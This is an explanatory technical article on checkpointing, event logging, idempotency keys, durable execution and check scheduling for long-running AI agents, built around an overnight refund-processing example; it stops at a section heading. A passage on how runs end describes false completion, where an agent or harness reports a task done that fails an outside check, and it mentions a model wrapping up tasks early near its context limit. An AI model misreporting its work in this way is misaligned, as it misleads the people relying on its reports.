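# Checkpointing, failure injection and stopping rules for long-running AI agents

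## How long-running agents work and how their runs break

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. A long-running agent repeats this loop for hours or days, during which a server may restart, a reply may get lost, or the agent may stop before the work is done. Engineers respond with checkpoints (saved states from which a run can resume), fault injection (deliberately causing failures in a test run to see what happens) and stopping rules (conditions for ending a run). Checkpoints and fault injection come from older work on fault-tolerant computing, but some of that work's assumptions don't hold when a language model is in the loop.

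Runs this long are no longer unusual. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which its coding agent, Codex, worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, an early tester of Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable reported runs of up to a dozen hours. Business tasks can last far longer, mostly because the agent has to wait. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, and then waits three weeks for the goods.

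These durations differ from the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model has an even chance of success, so it measures difficulty. Elapsed time is also a poor guide to whether a task is long-horizon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, tracking dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. By that standard, an hour of handling payments can be harder than a day of writing code.

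### The parts of an agent

Wang and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, keeps its state and ends the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a shell command, a web search or an operation at a remote service. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without another tool call. Codex resends the whole conversation with each query, so the model has only the information that the harness includes in the prompt.

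Many harnesses run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and processes a bad command can damage. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. No sandbox can undo a payment that has already gone through. Such a payment is an external effect, a change in a system that the agent's own checkpoints cannot restore.

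Suppose a shop has approved 40 customer refunds and leaves an agent to process them overnight. For each one, the agent calls a payment service to return the money, emails the customer a confirmation and ticks the customer off in a progress file. At refund 17, it sends the request to the payment service and gets no reply.

### Compaction

By refund 17, the prompt holds the output of about fifty tool calls. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that one call can use for input and output combined, so the prompt cannot keep growing. The usual remedy is compaction. Once the conversation passes some threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, often a summary that a model writes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found compaction in all five coding harnesses it examined. According to *Slipstream* (2026),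 systems trigger compaction well before the window is full, because models grow less accurate as their context lengthens, even when everything relevant is still there.

Compaction loses information, and compacting a text that already contains an earlier summary loses more. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that tosses coins through a tool and keeps a summary of fixed size, which eventually has to omit some of the outcomes. According to the same paper, an agent may not need its whole history in context if it can look up the relevant part. That depends on whether the harness kept the original somewhere, for instance in an event log, an append-only record of the run.

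It is harder to say how much this harms runs in practice. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, cut one successful run of each at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, and had twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its size. Continuing from the summary, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The everyday loss is probably smaller, because a tenth is a harsh target, the continuation got no more actions than the original run had needed from that point, and a task solved three times can still fail on a fourth try. The way the runs failed is more informative than the completion rates. The agent often repeated work until its actions ran out if the summary had left something out, and it tended to stop too early if the summary had presented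 a tentative finding as settled.

A resumed agent can mistake a plan for a fact in the same way. If the summary of the refund run reads "17: refund, then confirm", the agent cannot tell whether those steps were done or only planned. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) identifies this confusion as a general weakness of compaction and reports that most of 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems call for decisions and next steps.

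### Where the state of a run lives

Chen and colleagues also found that the damage depends on where an agent keeps its progress. On web-search tasks, where the evidence is in the context, success fell from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one. On coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because by the late cut much of the work was in the repository. Even with no history or summary, the agent finished 71.9% of the coding tasks when it started from the files as they stood at the late cut, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files.

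The state of a run includes its context and files. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds running processes and the state of remote services. A restart affects each of the four differently.

| Place | In the refund run | After a crash and restart | After a return to an earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Instructions, 16 finished refunds, one unanswered call | The harness must rebuild it from stored history | Goes back to the saved point |
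| Files | The progress file with 16 ticks | Survive if their disk does | Go back only if the checkpoint includes them |
| Running processes | The open request to the payment service, any timers | Usually vanish | Come back only from a checkpoint of process memory |
| Outside systems | 16 refunds and emails, perhaps a 17th refund | Stay as they are, or keep changing | Stay as they are, or keep changing |

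Hosting platforms differ in which parts of an agent survive a restart or crash. According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, stored state, database tables and scheduled tasks survive a restart, but variables in memory, timers and open requests do not. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log and the harness out of the container. Now the model receives a container failure as a failed tool call, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

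That design recovers the agent's history but does not change the state of the payment service. Runs can break when the four places hold inconsistent state. Rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update, as Guo and colleagues point out, and restoring files does not restore the processes that were using them. Suppose the harness returns to a checkpoint taken just after refund 10. The context and the progress file both show customers 11 to 16 as unpaid, although the payment service has already refunded them, so an agent that relies on those records pays six people twice. A mismatch also occurs if the harness restores the files but keeps the conversation, because the agent then reads about edits that no longer exist.

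Even a perfect checkpoint would not show whether the request for customer 17 went through. The request may never have arrived, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be on its way. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) restates an old principle of distributed systems, that an error message does not prove that the operation failed. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that, as a result, resending the request risks a duplicate and not resending it risks an unfinished task.

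The agent can try reconciliation, asking the payment service whether the refund exists before doing anything else. This helps, but it can still fail if the original request takes effect after the check. In a test run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), an agent's request to publish a post timed out. The agent listed the existing posts, published again, listed them once more and reported the task complete. The original request then took effect 90 seconds into the run, and the post appeared twice. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and act on it only once, guards against this if the service supports it. However, a model writes the request anew and may change it, while a conventional program can resend an identical one. Wang and colleagues warn that if the request changes, a key computed from the original no longer matches.

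### What the task requires

Whether the refund run went well depends on what the shop asked for, and "process these 40 refunds" leaves too much open. Wang and colleagues define a task by four parts, *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*):

- *G* is a test of the goal, applied to the final state. Each of the 40 customers has received the amount owed, once, and one confirmation.
- *I* is the set of conditions that must hold throughout. At no moment has any customer received more than the amount owed, and no confirmation goes out before its refund.
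- *A* is the set of permitted actions. The agent may look up and issue refunds and send the standard email; it may not edit orders or add names to the list.
- *B* is the budget, say eight hours and 400 tool calls.

*G* applies only to the end of the run, while *I* and *A* apply to every step of the trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, actions and observations. An agent that pays customer 17 twice and then recovers the second payment satisfies *G* but violates *I*, and a check of the final balances would not detect the violation.

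The same definition distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. Wang and colleagues, following older work on dependable computing, define a fault as a candidate cause, an error as a deviation in the state, and a failure as a breach of what the task required. The lost reply is a fault. If the agent's notes now list customer 17 as unpaid when the money has gone out, the run contains an error. A second payment is a failure. If the agent had written "17: unknown" instead, its notes would have been accurate and the fault would have caused no error. Faults can also start with the model, which may misread a result or choose badly despite having good information.

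Long runs need a way to recover from errors because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, then all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. The refund run needs at least 80 outside calls, and if each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 80 succeed is about 45%. Real steps are not independent, and a run can recover from an error, so Wang and colleagues treat this formula as a baseline only. They also present a model that includes recovery. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run that carries an error fails for good with probability 0.05. Without any repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 0.25 chance of repairing the error at each step, about six in ten survive. The model's probabilities are invented for illustration. It also assumes that errors can be repaired,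 which is doubtful for some errors, such as sending a confirmation email to the wrong customer.

### How a run ends

The best ending is verified success, in which a check outside the agent confirms *G* and the run has broken no required condition. A justified refusal or hand-over is next best, and is sometimes the right outcome. For example, the agent completes 39 refunds and passes number 17 to a person, with a note that the payment service has not confirmed it. Wang and colleagues call this safe termination when the task allows for it. It leaves the goal unmet but does no harm, and a score that counts only completed tasks would give it no credit.

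A budget stop happens when a run uses up its allowed time, money or tool calls. The harness ends the run at whatever step it has reached, perhaps between a refund and its confirmation, and does not undo the run's external effects. A crash ends a run without anyone deciding to stop it, but if the harness successfully resumes the run, the crash was only an interruption.

False completion occurs when the agent or harness reports the task done but the result fails an outside check. The ordinary agent loop makes this easy. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, a turn ends when the model sends a closing message, with no test of *G*. A crash can also pass for completion. Wang and colleagues found runs in which the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The clawed-back payment to customer 17 doesn't fit neatly into any of these endings, because the goal test passes but the record is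 still bad. A tester should count such runs separately.

The evidence comes from four kinds of source, which support different claims. Design documents such as Anthropic's establish what a system stores and how its builders expect it to recover, but give no failure rate. Mathematical models give exact results, but under assumptions that real agents may not meet. A controlled experiment can show that a fault caused what followed, because the tester can run the same task without the fault. However, the tester also chooses how often the fault occurs, so the resulting failure rate does not predict the rate in normal use. Failed runs and user reports show what happens in real use or in tests without deliberately introduced faults, but usually lack a count of the runs that went well. Their coverage can also be narrow. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, no action touched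 a shared or third-party system, so those runs provide almost no evidence about lost payments.

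## What to record so that a run can be rebuilt

When a harness restarts after a crash and resumes refund 17, it has only what it recorded before the crash. Like other actions with external effects, a refund has five steps: the harness records the intended refund, it sends the request, the payment service moves the money, the harness receives the reply, and it records the result. A crash can happen before, between or after these steps, and so can an interruption from routine maintenance. On Cloudflare's platform, for example, a redeployment can evict a running agent at any point.

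| When the crash happens | Log entries for customer 17 | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records the intention | None | No request went out |
| After the intention, before the request | Intention, no result | No request went out |
| After the request, before the effect | Intention, no result | The money may still move, or the request may get lost on the way |
| After the effect, before the reply | Intention, no result | The customer has the money |
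| After the reply, before the harness records it | Intention, no result | The customer has the money, and the proof disappeared with the harness's memory |
| After the harness records the result | Intention and result | The customer has the money; the email and the tick are still to do |

Four of the six crashes leave the same log, although in two of them the customer has the money and in one the harness never sent the request. The harness therefore has to treat an intention without a result as "unknown". It can then find out what happened by reconciliation, or resend the request with the same idempotency key. If the harness recorded only results, it would have no entry for customer 17 in five of the six cases, and the agent would pay as if for the first time.

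More careful logging can't close this gap, because the log and the payment service are separate systems and the harness cannot update both in one step. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out formal rules for how agent frameworks should resume, under which an effect counts as having happened even if its acknowledgement never arrived.

Every external effect has the same gap, but the harm from a blind retry varies. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare four cases. Someone has to close a second pull request (a proposed code change), a second card charge needs a refund, and a second email reaches everyone again. Publishing the same version of a software package twice only produces an error, because published versions cannot change. The slides recommend giving each effect a stable identity, such as an idempotency key or a version number, and embedding a searchable marker where the service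 offers neither. For example, the shop could put its refund-request number in each payment's description and search for it after a crash.

The harness should choose the idempotency key when it records the intention, and store the two together. A key computed from the text of the request is fragile, as Wang and colleagues warned. *Exactly once was hard before your agent could retry itself* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives examples of changes during a model's retry that can alter the key, such as a reworded argument, a number rounded differently or an added field. A key built from the shop's refund-request number stays the same however the model phrases the call. The customer's name would be a worse choice, because it would block a legitimate second refund to the same person.

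### The fields of an event

The table below lists what the event log should hold for an action like refund 17. The last three rows apply whenever the harness or the agent decides how to recover or decides to stop.

| Field | Example | Use after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and order | Event 150, follows event 149, with a timestamp and run number | Matches each result to its call and fixes the sequence |
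| Model and prompt version | Model release, version of the instructions, harness build | Helps explain a change of behaviour after a resume |
| Proposed action | Refund £38.50 on order 1017 | Gives the exact request to look up or resend |
| Authorisation | Allowed under the overnight refund policy; used by event 150 | Separates permitted actions from proposals, and prevents reuse |
| Idempotency key | refund-request-17 | Lets the payment service recognise a resend |
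| Receipt | Empty until the reply arrives, then the service's refund number | Supplies proof from the outside system |
| Checkpoint reference | Checkpoint 4, taken after refund 10 | Identifies the saved files and context that precede this event |
| Budget used | 49 of 400 tool calls, 70 minutes of 8 hours | Keeps a resumed run from starting on a fresh budget |
| Decision | Look up refund 17 before resending | Shows which path the run took |
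| Reason | The log has an intention and no result | Allows a later reader to judge the decision |
| Evidence | The service's answer to the lookup, with its time | Allows a later reader to check the facts behind it |

Much of this is already common practice. Session events in Anthropic's interface carry an identifier and a timestamp, and a separate event records whether a person allowed or denied a tool call. A client library documented on docs.rs lists further events from the same service, which record the tokens each model request used, why the agent paused, and errors with their retry status. GitHub's *Streaming events*, which documents a development kit for agents, describes events that each point to the previous one, so a program can trace the run backwards. The kit logs complete messages and tool results and restores them when the session resumes, but it doesn't store the fragments of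 text that stream to the user's screen.

The authorisation field needs more than a yes or no. If a workflow pauses for a manager's approval and two processes resume it at once, both may act on the same approval, as Khan observed in tests. Counting payments can miss this, because if the second process gets back the first's stored result, the customer receives only one payment even though the run has used the approval twice. In Khan's fix, each process must claim the approval in shared storage before starting work, and only one claim succeeds.

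The model and harness versions can help explain why a run stopped early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit, and added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became useless. Without both versions, an investigator could not tell whether an early stop in an old log came from a known weakness or from something in the task.

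Under Khan's rules, two recoveries from identical logs should skip the same tasks and repeat the same tasks, which is a useful test of how the decision, the reason and the evidence are recorded. A fixed rule in the harness can pass this test, but a model that reads the log and decides for itself may not, so it is more important to record what the model based its decision on. If the model writes that refund 17 "probably went through", that is a reason, while the payment service's answer would be the evidence.

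### Keeping the log outside the harness

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service that the company moved out of a single container, relies on such a log. As the harness works, it calls *emitEvent* to append each event to the session log. After a crash, a new harness starts with *wake* and fetches the log with *getSession*, so nothing inside the old harness has to survive. The sandbox can also be replaced, because the harness calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If a container fails and the model retries, the service builds a new container from a standard recipe.

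The separation also makes failures easier to diagnose. In the single-container design, engineers could watch a session only through a stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held customers' data.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point. That is plausible for everything that passed through the harness, but not for the outcome of refund 17. It is also less certain that files can be recovered. The service checkpoints a container when its session goes idle, but Anthropic does not explain what happens to files the agent wrote after that checkpoint if the container fails during a task.

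The log must also keep what compaction removes, because, as Anthropic points out, it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Suppose the summary at refund 30 reads "customers 1 to 29 refunded", and customer 5 then writes to say that no money arrived. The agent needs the receipt for refund 5, which the summary omits. In Managed Agents, the log stays complete however the harness trims the context. The harness can fetch any stretch of the log through *getEvents*, such as the few events before a particular action, and reshape them before the model sees them.

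A complete log also lets someone check the summary. If the summary lists refund 17 as done, they can look in the log for a receipt. Recording the summary as an event is also useful, because the original messages alone would not show what information the model had when it acted.

### Checkpoints in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, software for running evaluations of AI models, some of which last for days. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how Inspect resumes such an evaluation after a crash. Each checkpoint contains three classes of data:

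- the agent's own state, such as its messages and compaction history;
- files from chosen directories in the sandbox, by default the user's home directory;
- the evaluation's stored values and event history.

A user can schedule checkpoints by number of turns, elapsed time or number of tokens. The default is every 500,000 tokens. An agent can also request a checkpoint directly. Automatic checkpoints wait for the next turn boundary, when the agent has finished its tool calls and is about to query the model again. This avoids saving a half-finished action, but a ten-minute command can delay the checkpoint by up to ten minutes.

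Inspect first saves the agent's state and event history, then the sandbox files, and finally the checkpoint record, a small numbered file that marks the checkpoint as usable. If a crash interrupts the save, the next resume discards any data left without a record, so the agent never restarts with new messages and old files.

On a retry, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script, copies the saved files into it and restores the agent's state. It also restores the counters for tokens, cost, turns and time to their values at the checkpoint. If the refund agent had used six of its eight hours by then, it would resume with two hours left, and the time the system spent offline would not count. Work done between the checkpoint and the crash is not counted either, so a run that crashes repeatedly can exceed its limits. Inspect does not restore limits that apply to only part of a task.

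Inspect does not save running processes, open connections, unfinished tool calls or files outside the chosen directories. It skips every directory named *.cache*, even inside a chosen one. For a custom agent, it saves only variables the developer has registered, so an unregistered counter restarts from its initial value.

By default, Inspect issues a warning when a checkpoint fails and lets the run continue, because AISI treats durability as a convenience and not as a condition of a correct run. Unless the user limits consecutive failures, an agent could work for hours past its last good checkpoint. An agent can also make its own run impossible to resume by leaving files that Inspect refuses to restore, such as programs that would run with another user's privileges. Inspect checks files before restoring them because restoration runs with full administrative rights on files that a model has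 had control over.

Inspect's design also does not cover external effects. The difference from Managed Agents matters here because Inspect restores the event history as it stood at the checkpoint. If the last checkpoint came after refund 10, the resumed agent's history has no record of refunds 11 to 17, or even of the intention to make them. That is acceptable when the agent can change only what is inside the sandbox, as in many evaluations. An agent that handles payments needs a log that the harness writes continuously and that a restore does not rewind.

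### Replaying a journal of steps

Durable execution records progress more finely than periodic checkpoints do. According to *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, it reruns the program, skips the completed steps and rebuilds the program's state from the record.

morling.dev's *Building durable execution engine with SQLite* demonstrates this with a small engine. Its sample program calls a step five times, with the numbers 0 to 4. Each call prints a greeting and returns its number, and the program adds up the numbers. If the process dies after three calls, the engine supplies the recorded results 0, 1 and 2 on the second run without printing the greetings again. The program recalculates the running total of 3 from these results, so the total doesn't need to be saved. The engine then executes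 the fourth call normally.

Replaying a run works only if the program takes the same path both times. A model may choose a different action when asked the same question twice, so the harness has to record each model reply as a separate step. During a replay, the harness feeds the recorded replies back and queries the model only when they run out.

Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* compares the two approaches using a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a restart from the previous checkpoint runs all three actions from the beginning. A journal that records each action as a separate step would run only the database write. Restate sells durable execution, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the logic holds if the developer makes each action its own step. If all three form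 one step, replay runs them all too.

Even if each action is a separate step, the process can crash after the email is sent but before the engine records it. When it restarts, the engine finds no result and sends the email again. Durable execution thus reduces the uncertain part of a run from everything since the last checkpoint to the calls in progress at the time of the crash, and each of those calls still needs an idempotency key or a lookup.

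Developers also can't assume that a framework does what its documentation promises. Khan tested five agent frameworks at fixed versions, using scripted workflows without a language model, and no two behaved alike:

- CrewAI's documentation says that a restored run continues without repeating completed work. In the tests it repeated completed steps that had external effects.
- LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that a step may run again from its beginning, and tells them to make that safe.
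- LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after a planned pause, but did after Khan killed the process.
- The tested version of pydantic-graph could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.

These results show that a developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another can lose a protection without warning, but not how often this happens.

Even perfect replay leaves some problems. A journal preserves bad decisions too, so if the model misread an amount before the crash, the replayed run continues from the same misreading. Recorded facts can also become outdated. In Prakash's stock-ordering example, the supplier may raise its price after the agent has placed the order, and the journal would still contain the old quote. Prakash also lists code changes during a running task as a problem. If a developer inserts a step while the agent waits three weeks for a delivery,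 the recorded results may no longer match the program.

### What the tests of restoration measured

None of the accounts of Managed Agents, Inspect and Restate gives a rate of successful recovery. Anthropic reports that separating the harness from the container cut the median wait for a model's first token by roughly 60%, but that is a gain in speed, not reliability. Better evidence on measured recovery comes from two systems that take snapshots of sandboxes.

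In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a task still succeeds after its sandbox crashes. They used two agents with 100 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which covers varied command-line work, and a third with 100 tasks from SWE-Bench, which covers repairs to real software projects. Each agent had already solved its tasks in a run without failures. Wu and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs, caused one crash at a random point in each, and restored different parts of the state.

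| State restored after the crash | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes, with Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Saving only the conversation was almost useless for rebuilding a run, even for code repair. Saving the files as well was enough on SWE-Bench, where the result is a set of edits, but not on Terminal-Bench, where tasks often depend on a program that keeps running in the background. The required contents of a checkpoint therefore depend on the task, and a checkpointing system that has passed a test on coding tasks may still fail on a task that involves running a server.

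Because the model's replies came from a recording, the 100% result shows only that Crab restored a sandbox in which the original commands still worked, not that a live model would understand its situation after the crash. A smaller experiment by the same team, on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, suggests that this difference matters. When only the conversation was restored, success was 6% in replay and 28% with a live model, presumably because the live model could notice and repair some of the damage. When the files were restored as well, success was 48% in replay but only 34% with a live model. Wu and colleagues think the live model may notice something missing and take corrective actions that disturb the run further. They did not include Crab in this live comparison.

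Crab reduces checkpointing overhead by saving only when something has changed. It monitors the operating system for files, processes and memory that remain changed at the end of a turn. It can't detect these changes from the command alone, because about 60% of the tool calls in one set of traces were shell commands, and a command that runs a script could do almost anything. In a check against 2,063 hand-labelled turns, Crab missed no changes and wrongly flagged file changes in 2.3% of the turns that had none. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. Crab saves the remaining checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, and if the reply arrives early, holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

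Despite one crash per task, runs with Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crash and no checkpoints. Restarting from scratch took up to 1.67 times as long as those runs. Saving the full state on every turn was also correct, but took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a server, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks.

When the agent runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the last checkpoint and issues the command again without telling the agent. This is right for a command that changes only the sandbox, because the restore has erased any partial effects. But if the command had asked a payment service to send refund 17, the customer could receive the money twice. When the agent runs inside the sandbox, the restored agent may be a turn behind its files. Crab then feeds it the stored model replies until it catches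 up, without executing the finished actions again. Otherwise, an agent that had just added a line to a file would add it a second time.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a snapshot system built mainly for search, in which an agent tries one approach, backs out and tries another. The test runs averaged about 28 restores each, so speed mattered more than it does when recovering from an occasional crash. The system saves only the differences between steps. For files, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top for new changes. For processes, it keeps a frozen copy in memory that it can duplicate.

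DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to create a checkpoint, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. On the same workload, two existing sandbox products, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about a second to save and about half a second to restore. Saving and restoring took up 1–2% of the total running time with DeltaBox and 39–51% with the other two.

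DeltaBox's headline figure of 1.86 milliseconds does not apply to crash recovery, because it depends on the frozen copy in memory, which would not survive a machine failure. DeltaBox also writes a copy to disk in the background. Restoring from that copy took 9.29 milliseconds, but on a machine that was still running. The evidence for correctness also differs from Crab's. DeltaBox passed all 61 checks of its file system, including checks on deleted files that a program still has open, but Dong and colleagues did not crash agents partway through tasks and count how many finished.

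Neither system undoes anything outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues say that an agent can safely repeat a package download after a restore, but a remote database write needs help from the service or a compensating action. Planarian, built by Guo and colleagues, provides some of that help by recording in advance how to reverse a change. When an agent alters a database, Planarian saves the old values and the affected keys in the same transaction as the change, so the database keeps both or neither. In tests on system and database administration, managing state this way added 1–3% to completion time. Planarian also stores its notes on failed attempts separately from the restored state, so going back to an earlier point doesn't erase them.

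Saving the undo record inside the transaction works because the agent's side can write to the database it is changing. A payment service would not let the shop write to its database, and an email can't be recalled after it is sent, whatever was saved beforehand.

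## How often to save, and which saved state to resume from

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes time on redoing lost work. The standard way to balance the two is the Young/Daly formula, which J. W. Young derived for ordinary computing jobs in 1974 and J. T. Daly later refined. Suppose that each save holds up the run for a time *d*, that the harness saves after every *T* of work, and that crashes happen once every *M* on average. Saving then costs a share *d*/*T* of the working time. A crash can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, and crashes cost a share *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is about

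*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −*d*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), to zero gives the best interval, *T* = √(2*dM*), at which the two terms are equal.

If a save takes 20 seconds and a crash happens every 10 hours (36,000 seconds), then *T* = √(2 × 20 × 36,000) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

| Interval between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to redoing work | Total |
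|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33.3% | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| 20 minutes | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

The loss changes slowly near the best interval, so a rough estimate of *M* is good enough. An estimate off by a factor of two raises the loss from 3.3% to only about 3.5%.

Teams that train large models use the same reasoning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter language model, adds a fixed restart time for each crash, which raises the total time lost but doesn't change the best interval. That team saved every 48 minutes. Larger clusters crash more often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. At that rate, the best interval for a 20-second save would be 11 minutes.

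Saving an agent's checkpoint can take far less time than saving a training run's. If a save holds up the run for a hundredth of a second, roughly the time DeltaBox needed, and crashes still come every 10 hours, the best interval is about 27 seconds, so the harness may as well save after every turn. A fixed trigger, such as Inspect's default of 500,000 tokens, does not depend on *d* or *M*.

### Errors that surface only at a check

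Young/Daly assumes that a failure stops the run at once, as a crash does, but an agent usually carries on after a model's mistake. If it misreads an amount at refund 12, the error goes unnoticed until someone checks the work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out how often to check in that case. It treats a task as a chain of *n* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε, with a check after every *k* steps. If a check finds an error, the agent returns to the last checkpoint that passed and redoes the whole segment.

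One attempt at a segment costs *k* model calls plus the price of the check, *c*, also measured in model calls. All *k* steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so a segment needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average. There are *n*/*k* segments, which makes the expected cost

*C*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)/(1 − ε)ᵏ.

The exact optimum is *k* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*), where β = −ln(1 − ε). When ε is small and *c* is not too large, this is close to √(*c*/ε). The factor of 2 in the Young/Daly formula is absent here because an undetected error wastes the whole segment, whereas a crash wastes half of one on average.

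The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that the check is always right and uses the same resources however long the segment is, and that the agent can safely redo a segment. The last assumption is false for refunds unless idempotency keys protect every payment. In the refund run, the check has to happen before the agent sends any money.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. If each check counts as one model call, the formula predicts a total of about 34 calls per chain with a check after every step, 24 with a check after every fourth step, and 38 with a single check at the end. The measured total for checking every fourth step was 24.2. When a check counted as 1, 4 and 16 calls, the intervals with the lowest totals were 4,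 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. The last match is weak evidence, because when a check counts as 16 calls, the predicted totals for intervals of 8 and 16 steps are within 1% of each other.

In a further test on 100 new chains, with each check counted as 0.874 calls, a rule fixed in advance again chose to check every fourth step. One chain failed, and the average total of 25.2 calls matched the forecast. But the task suited the formula unusually well, because software could combine four arithmetic steps into one expression and check them with no more work than a single step. Even on this task, the error rate varied sharply along the chain, so a constant ε predicted the average total but not the error rate at each step.

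Checking every step is best when the work of a check grows in proportion to the length of the segment, as it might for a reviewer who has to read every action. Longer segments then don't reduce the total work of checking, and they increase the work to redo. Checking every step is also best when each check takes very little work. At an error rate of 5%, it beats checking every second step if a check takes less than about a ninth of the work of a model call.

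Real checks are imperfect, so a checkpoint can pass its check and still contain bad work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues give a formula for this case too. To use invented numbers, if 5% of steps are wrong, and the check accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, then about 1.1% of accepted steps are wrong. Over 80 steps, there is a 59% chance that at least one error gets through. A second, independent check of each step would cut this to 17%, but two checks by the same model may well miss the same errors.

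### Asking a person to check

Checks by a person are usually the most expensive kind. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise existing agents through five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, which is how most of these agents work. If the result looked wrong, participants usually searched the record from the start for the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

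The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling model that minimises the user's expected time. It works backwards from the last step, which is always checked. For each earlier step, it calculates which next check gives the shortest remaining time, counting the time to confirm a result, search for an error and redo the work. Unlike in the rule for arithmetic chains, the user locates the first error, so the agent keeps the correct steps before it. The model also allows each step a different chance of success, and it schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more accurate.

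In the main experiment, 48 participants compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Each used both methods on three simulated tasks:

- an 8-step shopping task, with each step 87.5% likely to be correct;
- a 12-step image-editing task, at 91%;
- a 16-step cooking game, at 93%.

The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. The effect depended heavily on where the error occurred. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late.

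The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the paired comparison contained an error, but at the stated accuracies about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks only add time. The simulation also held the agent's speed and accuracy fixed. The model counts only time, which is the wrong measure for an agent that can send money to the wrong customer. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

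### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

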